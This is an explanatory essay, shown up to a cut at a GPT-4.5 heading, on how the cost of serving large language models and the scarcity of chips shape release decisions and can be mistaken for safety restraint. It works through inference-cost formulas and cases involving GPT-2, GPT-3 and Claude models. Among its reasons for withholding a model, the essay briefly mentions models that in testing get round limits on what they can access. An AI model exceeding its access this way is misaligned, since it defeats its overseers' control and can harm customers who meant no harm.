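# How the cost of running AI models affects which ones are released, and how that is mistaken for caution

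## Why a finished model may not be released

Companies that develop large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not release every model they finish. They keep some models for their own staff, sell some only to chosen customers, and delay others for months. The usual public explanation is that the model is dangerous. But the models that worry their makers most also tend to be the largest, and large models are expensive to run. When a company holds back such a model, outsiders often cannot tell whether the reason was danger or cost.

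Building a model and running it are separate expenses. In training, the company adjusts billions of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model predicts text well. Inference, or serving, means running the trained model to answer requests. The company pays a very large sum once for training, then a small amount for every answer for as long as anyone uses the model. Companies measure usage in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, charges by the token for most of its usage-based sales.

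A company with a finished model can publish the weights, or parameters, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. It can instead keep the weights and sell access. It can also choose internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Internal deployment may come before release or replace it. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for six months before the public could use it.

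Staged deployment, in which a company opens a model to successively larger groups of users, falls between withholding the model and releasing it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) treats the time between stages as time for reducing risk, for instance by watching for malicious users and studying possible harms. A company that was only short of chips would also admit users in groups, so staging alone reveals little about a company's motive.

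A company may hold back a finished model because its release might cause harm, which is called risk-based restraint. It may also hold the model back because serving it costs too much or because its chips are worth more in another use, which is called economic withholding. One such use is automating the work of the company's own AI researchers, which Stix and colleagues expect to become very valuable.

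Two thought experiments help separate cost from danger as reasons for holding a model back. In the first, the model is just as dangerous but almost free to serve. If the company would then release it, cost was a necessary part of the reason. In the second, the model is just as expensive but harmless. If the company would release that version, danger was necessary. If it would release both versions, the decision to hold the model back depended on both reasons. If it would release neither, cost and danger were each enough alone, or there was some third reason. The company could then truthfully cite danger even though it would have held back a harmless version too.

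### The reasons companies have

At least seven reasons can lead a company to hold back a finished model:

- Misuse risk: people outside the company might use the model for fraud, propaganda or breaking into computers.
- Misbehaviour in tests: the model may do things its developers forbade, such as getting round limits on what it can access. This can harm a customer who meant no harm to anyone.
- Serving cost: each answer may take so much computing that few customers would pay a price that covers it.
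- Scarce chips: customers may be willing to pay, but the company may not have the machines. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, report that Anthropic typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts.
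- Fear of copying: rivals learn from what a company sells. Competitors copied the key insights behind o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, within months of its release, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. Stix and colleagues add that a company which expects the first developer of human-level AI to take the whole market may not want competitors to have the use of its best model on the way there.
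- Publicity: announcing that a model is too dangerous to release draws attention to the model and to the company.
- Government orders: a government may forbid a release, delay it or limit who gets access, whatever the company itself thinks of the costs and dangers.

Several of these reasons can apply to the same model. Understanding AI discussed five of them (all but publicity and government orders) in connection with Anthropic's 2026 decision not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available.

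### How model size links danger to cost

Of the seven reasons, cost and danger are hard to tell apart, even in a long record of releases and holds, because both depend on a model's size. Larger models need more computing for each token. They are also, as a rule, more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage, so its developers are more likely to find something alarming when they test it.

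```
                +--> capability --> danger finding --(?)--+
                |                                         |
                |                                         v
  model size ---+                                       hold
                |                                         ^
                |                                         |
                +--> serving cost ------------------(?)---+
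```

Each arrow in the diagram means "tends to cause", and the two with question marks are in dispute. Statisticians call model size a confounder here because it influences both the supposed cause (the danger finding) and the supposed effect (the hold), which makes the correlation between them misleading. Danger findings and holds would occur together even if the upper question-marked arrow did not exist.

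When a company's dangerous models are also its expensive ones, its release decisions alone don't show whether it held them back for safety or to save money. Suppose a company trains six models, three small and three large. The large ones fail its danger tests and cost ten times as much to serve, and the company releases only the small ones. These decisions match the test results perfectly, but the company would have made the same decisions if it had ignored the tests and considered only serving costs. More models of the same two kinds would not help an observer tell which explanation is right. The observer would need to see what the company does with a model that is dangerous but cheap to serve, or one that is harmless but expensive.

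In practice, the links are looser than in this example. A small model with better training can outperform an older large one. Capability also has its own economic effects, because a better model attracts more customers, who need more chips, and is worth more to the company's own researchers. So danger and economic pressure can rise together even when model size stays the same.

The standard way to control for cost is to compare withheld models with released models of the same size and serving cost, but outsiders mostly lack the data to do this. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, a category that includes model size. The average score was 41, down 17 points from the year before, though part of the fall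 may reflect stricter indicators.

The amount of computing used to train a model would be a rough substitute for its size, but companies don't disclose that either. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found no company-reported figure for any of the leading models on her timeline. Estimates by the research group Epoch AI can be wrong by a factor of as much as 30, and almost all the leading models of the past year have no estimate.

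Unit costs and chip use are no easier to find. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a public share sale gave investors the company's first audited annual accounts. The filing includes revenue ($33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026) and total computing costs. But Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic left out how many tokens it processed for customers, what it earned and spent per token, and how much of its contracted capacity had arrived or was in use. Without those figures, outsiders can't work out what a particular model costs to serve or how many chips were free to serve it.

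A model that stays inside the company is even harder to observe. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that most legal duties to disclose begin when a company releases a system externally. This secrecy isn't evidence of an economic motive, because companies have ordinary competitive reasons to hide their costs, and a company that held a model back purely out of caution would probably hide them too.

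### GPT-2: a hold that cost cannot explain

One early case does not involve the lower path of the diagram. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. It withheld the full model and published a version about 8% of its size. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it did this out of concern about malicious uses, including fake news, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. It then published versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

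OpenAI called this staged release. The stages were based mainly on model size rather than groups of users, although selected research partners got the larger versions early. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. It was using size as a rough measure of danger. In May it judged that the medium model had a higher risk of misuse than the small one, but a substantially lower risk than the full one.

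OpenAI did not list serving cost among the factors in its May decision. The factors it listed included how easily people could produce coherent text with each model size, how soon others would replicate the work, what uses had already appeared, and how strong the demand was for beneficial uses. Serving cost was irrelevant because OpenAI was deciding whether to put a file online. Anyone who downloaded GPT-2 would run it on their own machine and pay for their own electricity, so OpenAI would have had no inference bill however many people used it. A release also would not have taken chips away from its researchers.

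The findings OpenAI gathered between stages were about harm. In August it reported research from Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. Programs for detecting machine-written text reached accuracies in the low to mid 90s percent, but OpenAI thought a usable detector would need at least 99.9%. By November Cornell had credibility scores of 6.91 out of 10 for the full model and 6.72 for the next largest, and OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to release the full model. OpenAI had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although another partner had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

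That is roughly how risk-based restraint should work, with the company's view of the danger shaping the timetable. But the last few months of the hold were partly a demonstration. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI still kept to its original plan because it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

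Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive for withholding the model. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before publishing its research, and that headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. This shows that OpenAI sought attention, but not that it would otherwise have published the weights at once. Its months of work with outside researchers are evidence that it would not have.

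### GPT-3: revenue, running costs and misuse together

OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, and in June 2020 offered access to it through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends text to OpenAI's computers and gets the model's continuation back. OpenAI now had to pay for the computing behind every answer.

When it launched its API, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. The first was revenue to help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The second was that many of the models were very large, took a lot of expertise to deploy and were "very expensive to run", so only larger companies could have used the weights. The third was misuse. OpenAI could cut off a customer who abused the API but could not take back published weights. It did not say which reason mattered most.

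The second reason concerns what other people would have had to spend to run GPT-3. Publishing its weights would not have required OpenAI to pay for other people's use of the model, just as publishing GPT-2's had not, so the expense of running GPT-3 cannot by itself explain why OpenAI kept the weights. The expense did make the weights less useful to most outsiders and a hosted service more attractive to them, which supported the first reason, since OpenAI could charge for the service. This was not economic withholding in the strict sense, because OpenAI chose a form of release that required it to pay for running the model and brought in income to cover that expense.

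A second restriction on GPT-3 fits the diagram better. OpenAI first offered the API in a private beta, a trial for approved users, explaining that it could not anticipate all the consequences of the technology. It reviewed each proposed application before the application could go live. Tens of thousands of people applied to a separate programme for academic researchers, and OpenAI started with a very small number of them. Careful vetting would produce a short list of users, but so would a shortage of computing capacity. OpenAI did not mention a shortage and published no figures that would let anyone check for one.

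Four years later, OpenAI left running costs out of its account of the decision. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, had asked for views on models with openly available weights, and OpenAI (2024) replied with a short history of its release decisions. It wrote that it had had "several motivations" for the API and quoted two of its statements from 2020, one about revenue and one about misuse. It omitted the statement between them, about models being very expensive to run. OpenAI may have simply considered that statement less relevant, since the agency was asking about the risks and benefits of open weights, and it did keep the commercial reason. But an official who relied on the 2024 letter would not have learned that running costs had played any part in the decision.

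## What it costs to serve a large model, and on which chips

Outsiders can estimate what it costs to serve a model without the companies' own figures, because the cost follows from the size of the model and the speed of the chips, and chip makers publish those speeds. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) starts with a model small enough to fit on one chip, then adds the complications of larger models.

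### One model on one chip

A language model generates its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and do about two arithmetic operations with each, a multiplication and an addition. The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the time per token, or latency, is whichever takes longer.

A chip rarely works for one user alone. Operators group requests from many users into a batch, and the chip reads the parameters once for the whole batch. It has to do the arithmetic separately for every request. Erdil's formulas for this simplest case are:

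```
reading time     =  p × N / W
arithmetic time  =  2 × N × b / C

time per token   =  the longer of the two
chip time spent on each token  =  time per token / b
```

Here N is the number of parameters, p the number of bytes per parameter, W the memory bandwidth (how many bytes the chip reads per second), C the number of operations the chip does per second, and b the number of requests in the batch.

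While the batch is small, reading takes longer than arithmetic, and the operator can add requests without slowing anyone down. Each new request splits the same reading cost one more way. This stops when the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. After that, every extra request lengthens everyone's wait and saves no money. Setting the two times equal gives the best batch:

```
p × N / W  =  2 × N × b / C     so     b  =  p × C / (2 × W)
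```

On a given chip, the best batch size is the same for a small model as for a large one, as long as every token uses every parameter, because the number of parameters cancels out of the calculation. An operator with more requests than fit in a batch of that size does better running a second copy of the model.

A model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each can run on one Nvidia H100, a chip made for AI data centres. The H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second and does about 990 trillion operations a second. Reading the 16 billion bytes of parameters takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token of one request takes 16 microseconds, so the best batch is about 295 requests, at which point the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Each user then gets 209 tokens a second, and the chip produces about 62,000 a second, or 223 million an hour. If the chip rents for $2 an hour,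 a million tokens cost just under one cent.

| Requests in the batch | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 ms | 209 | $2.65 |
| 32 | 4.8 ms | 209 | $0.08 |
| 295 | 4.8 ms | 209 | $0.009 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 ms | 62 | $0.009 |

The example is simplified. Chips don't reach their advertised speeds. Erdil assumes they sustain 70% of the advertised arithmetic speed and 75% of the bandwidth, which would raise the full-batch cost to about 1.3 cents. The formulas cover only generating answers, and leave out processing the user's prompt and the memory a conversation takes up. They also assume requests arrive steadily enough to keep the batch full day and night. The rental price is uncertain too. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* (2026), puts the cost of owning and running an H100 at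 $1.17 an hour for a very large cloud company.

Real prices are much higher than one cent. Erdil cites a provider that sold Llama 3 8B, a Meta model of this size, for 20 cents per million tokens. But the provider delivered about 400 tokens a second, nearly twice what one H100 can produce in the example, so it must have spread the model over several chips.

The difference between one request and 295 matters for release decisions. A company that opens a model to a few dozen customers may not get enough requests to fill its batches, and then it pays many times more per token than it would after a general release. Limiting a release can therefore cause a high cost per token, even if the cost looks like the reason for the limit.

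### Buying speed with more chips

Two chips can each hold half of the model and read their halves at the same time, which cuts the reading time in half. But the chips must then combine their partial results. A model does its calculations in a series of layers, and Erdil counts four such combinations per layer. He estimates that each one takes about 2 microseconds times (√n − 1), where n is the number of chips. The time per token becomes:

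```
layers × 4 × 2 µs × (√n − 1)   +   (longer of reading and arithmetic time) / n
```

Adding chips shrinks the second term but enlarges the first, so beyond a certain number, more chips make the model slower. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Erdil finds that speed peaks at 966 tokens a second with 11 H100s. That is less than five times the speed of a single H100, so each token costs more than twice as much.

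Larger models have lower top speeds. In Erdil's formula, the shortest possible time per token rises with the cube root of the number of parameters and the two-thirds power of the number of layers. Designers increase the number of layers roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters, so the shortest time grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Google researchers' measurements on three versions of PaLM fit this rule well: 4 milliseconds per token at 8 billion parameters, 13 at 62 billion and 32 at 540 billion. A model a hundred times larger will be about ten times slower at its top speed, however much its owner spends on chips of the same kind.

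The formula above also leaves out the size of the messages that chips send each other. Requests in a batch share one read of the parameters, but each request adds to the messages. To serve a model quickly, an operator has to keep the messages short by using small batches, which cost more per request. The cost of serving a model therefore depends on how fast the company chooses to run it.

Some companies charge more for faster output from the same model. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Reiner Pope* (2026), Patel mentions "fast modes" that deliver tokens 2.5 times as quickly for six times the price. Pope, who worked on chip design at Google and now runs the chip start-up MatX, attributes the difference mainly to batch size. He says that serving users without batching can cost a thousand times more than serving them in large batches.

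### Mixture-of-experts models and long conversations

In the models described so far, every token uses every parameter. Many large models now have a different design, the mixture of experts, in which most layers contain many separate blocks ("experts") and each token passes through only a few of them. The size of such a model is given both as total parameters and as active parameters, which are the ones it uses for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the computation for training it at 250 billion operations per token. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that uses all its parameters for every token, needs 2,448 billion.

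The saving applies to arithmetic much more than to reading, because different requests in a batch need different experts. If each token uses one expert in 32, as in DeepSeek-V3, the chance that no request in the batch needs a given expert is (1 − 1/32)^b. With 32 requests the chips already read about 64% of the experts for each token they produce. With 247 they read practically all of them. In a large batch, then, the arithmetic depends on the active parameters and the reading on the total, and the best batch grows by the ratio between the two:

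```
b  =  p × C / (2 × W)  ×  total parameters / active parameters
```

For DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, this gives a batch of about 295 × 18, or more than 5,000 requests. Pope told Dwarkesh Patel that the first factor has stayed near 300 through several generations of chips, and that operators usually use two or three times the calculated batch size. A large company has that many simultaneous requests for its main product, but may not for a model it sells only to chosen customers.

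Erdil's complete model accounts for all this and for speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. The table gives the speeds and costs that Erdil expects operators to choose if customers value speed highly and an H100 costs $2 an hour. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design, so that row uses a description from outside the company.

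| Model | Total parameters | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens | H100s per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 107 | $0.27 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 61 | $1.31 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 116 | $1.10 | 54 |
| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion (rumoured) | 61 | $4.53 | 100 |

DeepSeek-V3 is larger than Llama 3.1 405B, but it is cheaper and almost twice as fast. Total size is a poor guide to cost when designs differ. It is a better guide among models of similar design, so danger and cost are still confounded, though less than they would be if cost always rose with size.

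Long conversations need memory of their own. To write the next token, a model uses stored intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation. Engineers call this store the key-value cache. Every conversation has its own, so users can't share the cost of reading it. Pope's formula for the reading time, as Dwarkesh (2026) gives it in *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, adds the caches to the parameters. In the notation used above, with L for the length of a conversation in tokens and k for the bytes stored per token, it is:

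```
reading time  =  (p × total parameters  +  b × L × k) / W
```

Zhao and colleagues give k, the cache needed per token, as 516 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 405B and 70 kilobytes for DeepSeek-V3, whose designers found a way to compress the cache. On Llama, a conversation of 100,000 tokens, about 75,000 words, takes up 52 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, the model fills 405 gigabytes, and the remaining 235 can hold four such conversations. The server therefore can't reach the best batch size of 295, and only four users split the cost of reading the parameters. With DeepSeek's smaller cache, the same 235 gigabytes would hold 33 conversations.

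Processing a prompt token costs less than generating an output token. The chip can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so even a single user's prompt works like a large batch. That is one reason companies charge less for input tokens than for output tokens.

### Why very large models need large scale-up domains

When a model is too large for one chip, the cost of serving it depends heavily on how fast the chips can exchange data. An H100 can send 450 gigabytes a second to the other chips in its server, but only 50 to chips in other servers. Chips joined by the faster links form a scale-up domain, which can work much like one large chip with pooled memory. For the H100, the domain is a single server of eight chips.

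Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to the speed of the connections between chips, because in almost every layer the system has to send each token to the chips that hold its experts and then collect the results. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast DeepSeek-V3 could run if this traffic were the only limit. At 50 gigabytes a second, the traffic for one layer takes 242 microseconds, so 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds and the model can't exceed 67 tokens a second. At 900 gigabytes a second, the speed inside Nvidia's newer 72-chip racks, the limit rises to about 1,200, which they describe as purely theoretical.

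Measurements show a smaller but still large effect. Nvidia sells its Blackwell generation of chips both in eight-chip servers (B200) and in racks that join 72 chips into one domain (GB200 NVL72). SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* (2026) compares the two on a DeepSeek model of the same size as V3, counting input and output tokens together:

| Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens, 72-chip rack | Cost per million tokens, 8-chip servers |
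|---|---|---|
| 25 | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| 75 | $0.07 | $0.08 |
| 125 | $0.15 | $0.58 |
| 200 | $1.42 | $1.63 |
| 250 | $3.30 | $2.81 |

At 125 tokens a second, the rack is almost four times cheaper than the small servers. At 25 there is no difference, and at 250 the small servers are cheaper, because batches at that speed are so small that eight chips can handle them. The pattern also changes with the software. Three months earlier, *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) had found that each chip in the rack produced nearly three times as much as a B200 at 60 tokens a second, but had almost no advantage at 130.

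Larger models gain more from the rack. SemiAnalysis compared the cost of serving DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion total parameters, at three speeds. At the slowest, a million tokens cost 0.8 cents on a rack of GB300s, an improved Blackwell chip, and 5.9 cents on B200 servers. The rack handled nearly a thousand requests at a time, while the servers handled about 14. At the two faster speeds, the servers were slightly cheaper.

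Memory capacity also affects cost, separately from the links between chips. A GB300 has 50% more memory than a GB200, with the same bandwidth and the same 72-chip domain. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* (2026) found that the extra memory made DeepSeek-V4-Pro 2.3 times cheaper to serve at 27 tokens a second, even though the chip costs 20% more per hour, because the operator could run larger batches of prompts. At 16 tokens a second, serving the model cost the same on both racks. Erdil had pointed out why more memory should stop helping at high speeds. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read all its memory, so above about 41 tokens a second it would not have time to read any additional memory for each token.

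A new generation of chips can therefore help some models much more than others. For Llama 3 70B, Erdil finds that each new Nvidia generation up to the H100 raised the speed at a given cost by only about 25%. Patel and colleagues, running a large DeepSeek model at 75 tokens a second, measured up to 55 times more output per chip on a GB200 rack than on H100s. The two numbers measure different things, and the second is so high partly because 75 tokens a second was close to the limit of what H100s could do with that model. But a company whose newest model is too large for the chips it owns is in the same position.

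Companies can still run a large model on small domains. A reader of *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, objected that DeepSeek itself served V3 on groups of 320 chips in 40 ordinary servers. The SemiAnalysis figures support the objection for slow service, where the servers matched the rack, but they also show that serving a very large model quickly on small domains costs several times as much.

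### How chip deliveries can set a release date

In *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, uses public chip specifications to estimate the largest model that companies could reasonably sell in each year. He sets a minimum speed of 80 tokens a second and assumes that each pass through the model yields three tokens, because the system drafts tokens ahead and then checks them. A pass can therefore take up to 37.5 milliseconds. He allots half the memory to parameters and half to conversations.

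An operator can split a model's layers across a chain of domains, but each request must then wait for every domain to read its share. A GB200 rack takes 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory, or 12 to read the half that holds parameters. A chain of two racks needs 24 milliseconds for the parameters and 12 for the conversations, which is within the limit, but a chain of three exceeds it. At half a byte per parameter, two racks hold about 27 trillion parameters.

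Nesov compares these ceilings with his own estimates of the size that would have made the best use of the computing available for training.

| Year | Scale-up domain | Memory per domain | Largest model that could run at 80 tokens a second | Size that training would favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100 server | 0.64 TB | 1.3 trillion | about 1.4 trillion |
| 2024 | H200 server | 1.1 TB | 1.1 trillion | 4.2 trillion |
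| 2025 | GB200 rack | 14 TB | 27 trillion | 7.2 trillion |
| 2026 | GB300 rack | 20 TB | 20 trillion | 10 trillion |

By this estimate, the constraint was tightest in 2024, when companies could afford to train models about three times larger than they could serve at a reasonable speed. They had to train smaller models or serve large ones slowly and charge a high price. Pope seems to agree. According to third-party notes on his interview, *How GPT-5, Claude, and Gemini are actually trained and served* (2026), he said models appeared to stall at about a trillion parameters until late 2025 because larger ones did not fit in the domains of the H100 generation.

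A company may not be able to sell a large model to everyone until well after the hardware for serving it launches. In his *Shortform*, Nesov notes that the GB200 rack came out in 2024 but that companies would not finish building it in bulk until 2026. A company with the first few racks can serve a large model to some customers but not all. Nesov therefore expected OpenAI to keep the smaller GPT-5 as its main model until the second half of 2026, and to restrict any larger one through price or usage limits. He thought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, might be able to offer a large model to all its users sooner because it had fewer of them. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released before it had such racks, is probably an earlier example of a large model constrained by hardware.

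Once the new chips arrive, capacity can grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

During a shortage like this, the dates of a staged deployment can depend on when racks are delivered. But a company with billions of dollars in revenue can afford a few racks for a small group of outside users. At the $2.65 per chip-hour that SemiAnalysis uses for the GB300, a full rack costs about $190 an hour, or $1.7 million a year. Serving cost can therefore explain why a company doesn't sell a model to everyone, but it hardly explains withholding the model from all outside users.

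### Outside estimates for Claude Opus and Claude Mythos

Nesov has applied this reasoning to Anthropic's models, whose sizes are secret. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, then $5 and $25 for Opus 4.5 later in 2025. The obvious explanation is that Opus 4.5 is a smaller model, and other forum members have pointed out that it also generates text faster. Nesov thinks the model stayed large and the hardware changed. In his account, Anthropic had to serve the earlier versions before it had enough machines with large scale-up domains. By the time of Opus 4.5, it probably had plenty of Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra systems, each of which joins 64 chips and 6 terabytes of memory.

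The higher speed could come from either a smaller model or a larger domain. Anthropic could also have lowered its price to compete, regardless of its costs. But the hardware explanation is plausible because several of the measured gaps between small and large domains exceed a factor of three. If it is right, chip deliveries turned a very large model from a luxury into an ordinary product within months, and anyone who judged the model's size by its price would have wrongly concluded that it was smaller than before.

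Nesov made a similar argument in 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not make generally available. If Mythos has more than 10 trillion total parameters, he wrote, Anthropic could serve it efficiently only on Google's seventh-generation AI chip, the TPUv7, also called Ironwood. Even the smallest standard group, of 256 chips, has about 50 terabytes of memory in one domain. Anthropic was due to get a gigawatt's worth of TPUv7s during 2026. Until those chips arrived, he estimated, each token would cost at least twice as much on Trainium 2 Ultra, and more still on eight-chip Nvidia servers, which would also be very slow.

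Another forum member replied that customers could already use Mythos Preview through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, which don't run on Google's chips. Nesov accepted that GB300 racks would probably do as well, but said that few were available yet. The model could therefore run without Google's chips, but this doesn't settle whether Anthropic could have served it to everyone without them. The argument also depends on a model size that Anthropic has never confirmed.

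Nesov later estimated what Anthropic spends on each token. For Claude Mythos 5, he guesses 10 trillion total parameters and 1.3 trillion active ones, based on another guess about how many chips Anthropic used for training. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a million input tokens take 2.6 million trillion operations. A GB300 running at 60% of its advertised speed would do that in 0.24 hours, which costs 79 cents at $3.30 an hour.

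The cost of output tokens takes more steps to calculate. At one byte per parameter, the model fills about half of a rack's 20 terabytes of memory. Nesov assumes conversations of 500,000 tokens with 230 kilobytes of cache per token, so each conversation needs 115 gigabytes and about 87 fit in the other half. On every pass, the chips read the model and all the caches, or about 230 gigabytes per conversation. If each pass produces three tokens per conversation and the chips reach 70% of their advertised memory bandwidth, a million output tokens take 3.8 chip-hours and cost $12.50.

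| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (Nesov's guess) | 3 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Active parameters (guess) | 650 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| Hardware (guess) | Trainium 2 Ultra | GB300 rack |
| Estimated cost per million input / output tokens | $0.57 / $9.00 | $0.79 / $12.50 |
| List price per million input / output tokens | $5 / $25 | $10 / $50 |
| Implied gross margin | 83–84% | 88–89% |

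The gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for computing, depends on how customers use the model. Nesov assumes that 98% of tokens are input, and that 80 to 95% of those repeat text the system has already processed and stored. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for stored text, and Nesov counts the cost of serving it as zero. If 90% of the input is stored text, an average million tokens on Mythos 5 brings in about $2.86 and costs about 33 cents.

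Any of these inputs could be quite wrong. If Opus 4.8 has 400 billion active parameters, for example, its margin rises to between 87 and 89%. An analyst firm estimated Anthropic's margin at more than 80% on Opus 4.8 and more than 85% on API sales overall, which Nesov found consistent with his results. But he suspected that the firm had partly worked backwards from the computing capacity Anthropic could have had, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems.

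The general conclusion can hold even if the estimates are far off. If the true cost of Mythos 5 were three times the estimate, the margin would still be about 66%. Anthropic would lose money on an average token at list price only if the true cost were almost nine times the estimate. Nesov expects high margins to continue with much larger models. He calculates that a 240-trillion-parameter model in 2028 could earn a 70% margin at $14 per million input tokens and $70 per million output tokens, if the company had racks large enough to hold it.

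On these numbers, the cost per token is a poor reason for a company with suitable chips to withhold even the largest models. A shortage of chips is a better reason, and the high margins may be a sign of one. Nesov points out that a company that can't get more computing has little to gain from lower prices, because it couldn't serve the extra customers.

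## How companies divide scarce chips between customers and research

A company that is short of chips can profit from every token it sells from a large model and still earn less than it would by using the chips for something else. The opportunity cost of compute is what the same chips would have earned or produced in their best other use. It can be many times what the chips cost to rent.

### Competing uses for one chip-hour

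All the numbers in this example are invented. A company has two finished models and 1,000 chips, each of which costs $3 an hour. In an hour, one chip can produce 8 million tokens with the small model or 1 million with the large one.

| Model | Tokens per chip-hour | Price per million tokens | Revenue per chip-hour | Left after paying for the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8 million | $25 | $200 | $197 |
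| Large | 1 million | $125 | $125 | $122 |

The large model brings in about 42 times what its chips cost. But the company loses $75 in revenue for each chip-hour it moves from the small model to the large one. A large-model token takes as much chip time as eight small-model tokens, so the company would have to charge more than $200 per million large-model tokens to earn more than it does from the small model. If customers won't pay that, the company makes more money by not selling the large model.

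This holds only while chips are short. Suppose customers want enough of the small model, at $25, to keep 1,200 chips busy. With 1,000 chips, the company sells none of the large model. With another 500, it can meet all the demand for the small model and use the remaining 300 chips to run the large model, earning $37,500 an hour. The company now releases a model it was holding back, although the model is as dangerous as before. If the company also ran safety tests while it waited for the chips, an outsider could easily think the tests were the reason for the release.

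A few customers might pay $300 per million tokens, and the company could sell only to them. A shortage will therefore often lead to a high price or limited access rather than no release. But with so few customers, some batches may run partly empty. If a chip then produces only 200,000 large-model tokens an hour, the company needs to charge $1,000 per million to match what the small model earns.

The company's researchers want the same chips, both to train the large model's successor and to run the large model itself, which can help them write code and run experiments. Suppose the first chips are each worth $400 an hour to research, and each further chip is worth less because the researchers try their best ideas first. The company should give research more chips until the next one would be worth less than the $200 an hour it could earn from the small model. If that happens at 400 chips, the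 other 600 serve the small model. Staff then use the large model all day, but customers can't buy it. If research were worth only $150 an hour from the start, it would be worth more than selling the large model but less than selling the small one, so the large model would go unused.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the economics of one AI company. Its baseline assumption is that research speed rises with the square root of the computing used for it, so a company that halved its research computing would keep 71% of its research speed. Under this assumption, the last chips given to research add much less than the first, which limits how far research can crowd out customers.

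Real companies can move chips between these uses, though not perfectly. In a 2026 filing quoted by Gan, Anthropic calls its computing "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. It also says that demand has historically exceeded its capacity, and warns that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. According to Gan, one leading company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That share doesn't show that the company would assign an additional chip to research rather than to customers.

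A company can also use the chips it keeps from customers for research on making models safer. Gan's paper is mainly about this choice. In a scenario that assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe, early safety research lowers the chance to 51%, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. The percentages depend on assumptions that others might reject. Still, a company that sold less to do such research would have a safety motive for what looked like an ordinary shortage.

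### What OpenAI did when it ran short

In August 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company would be very profitable if it did not pay for training (Willison, 2025). He also said that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5, its newest release, but "we just can't offer them, because we don't have the capacity" (Fortune, 2025). He was arguing at the time for trillions of dollars of data-centre construction, so he had a reason to stress the shortage.

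After GPT-5's launch, Altman said OpenAI would put paying ChatGPT users first and make sure they got more total use than before, The Stack reported. API customers came next, up to the capacity OpenAI had already allocated and promised to them. A company has good reasons to protect existing customers, since those who lose service may move to a rival and not return. But a new model can then be left waiting for chips even when its buyers would pay more than existing customers do.

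### GPT-4.5: a model OpenAI found too expensive to keep selling

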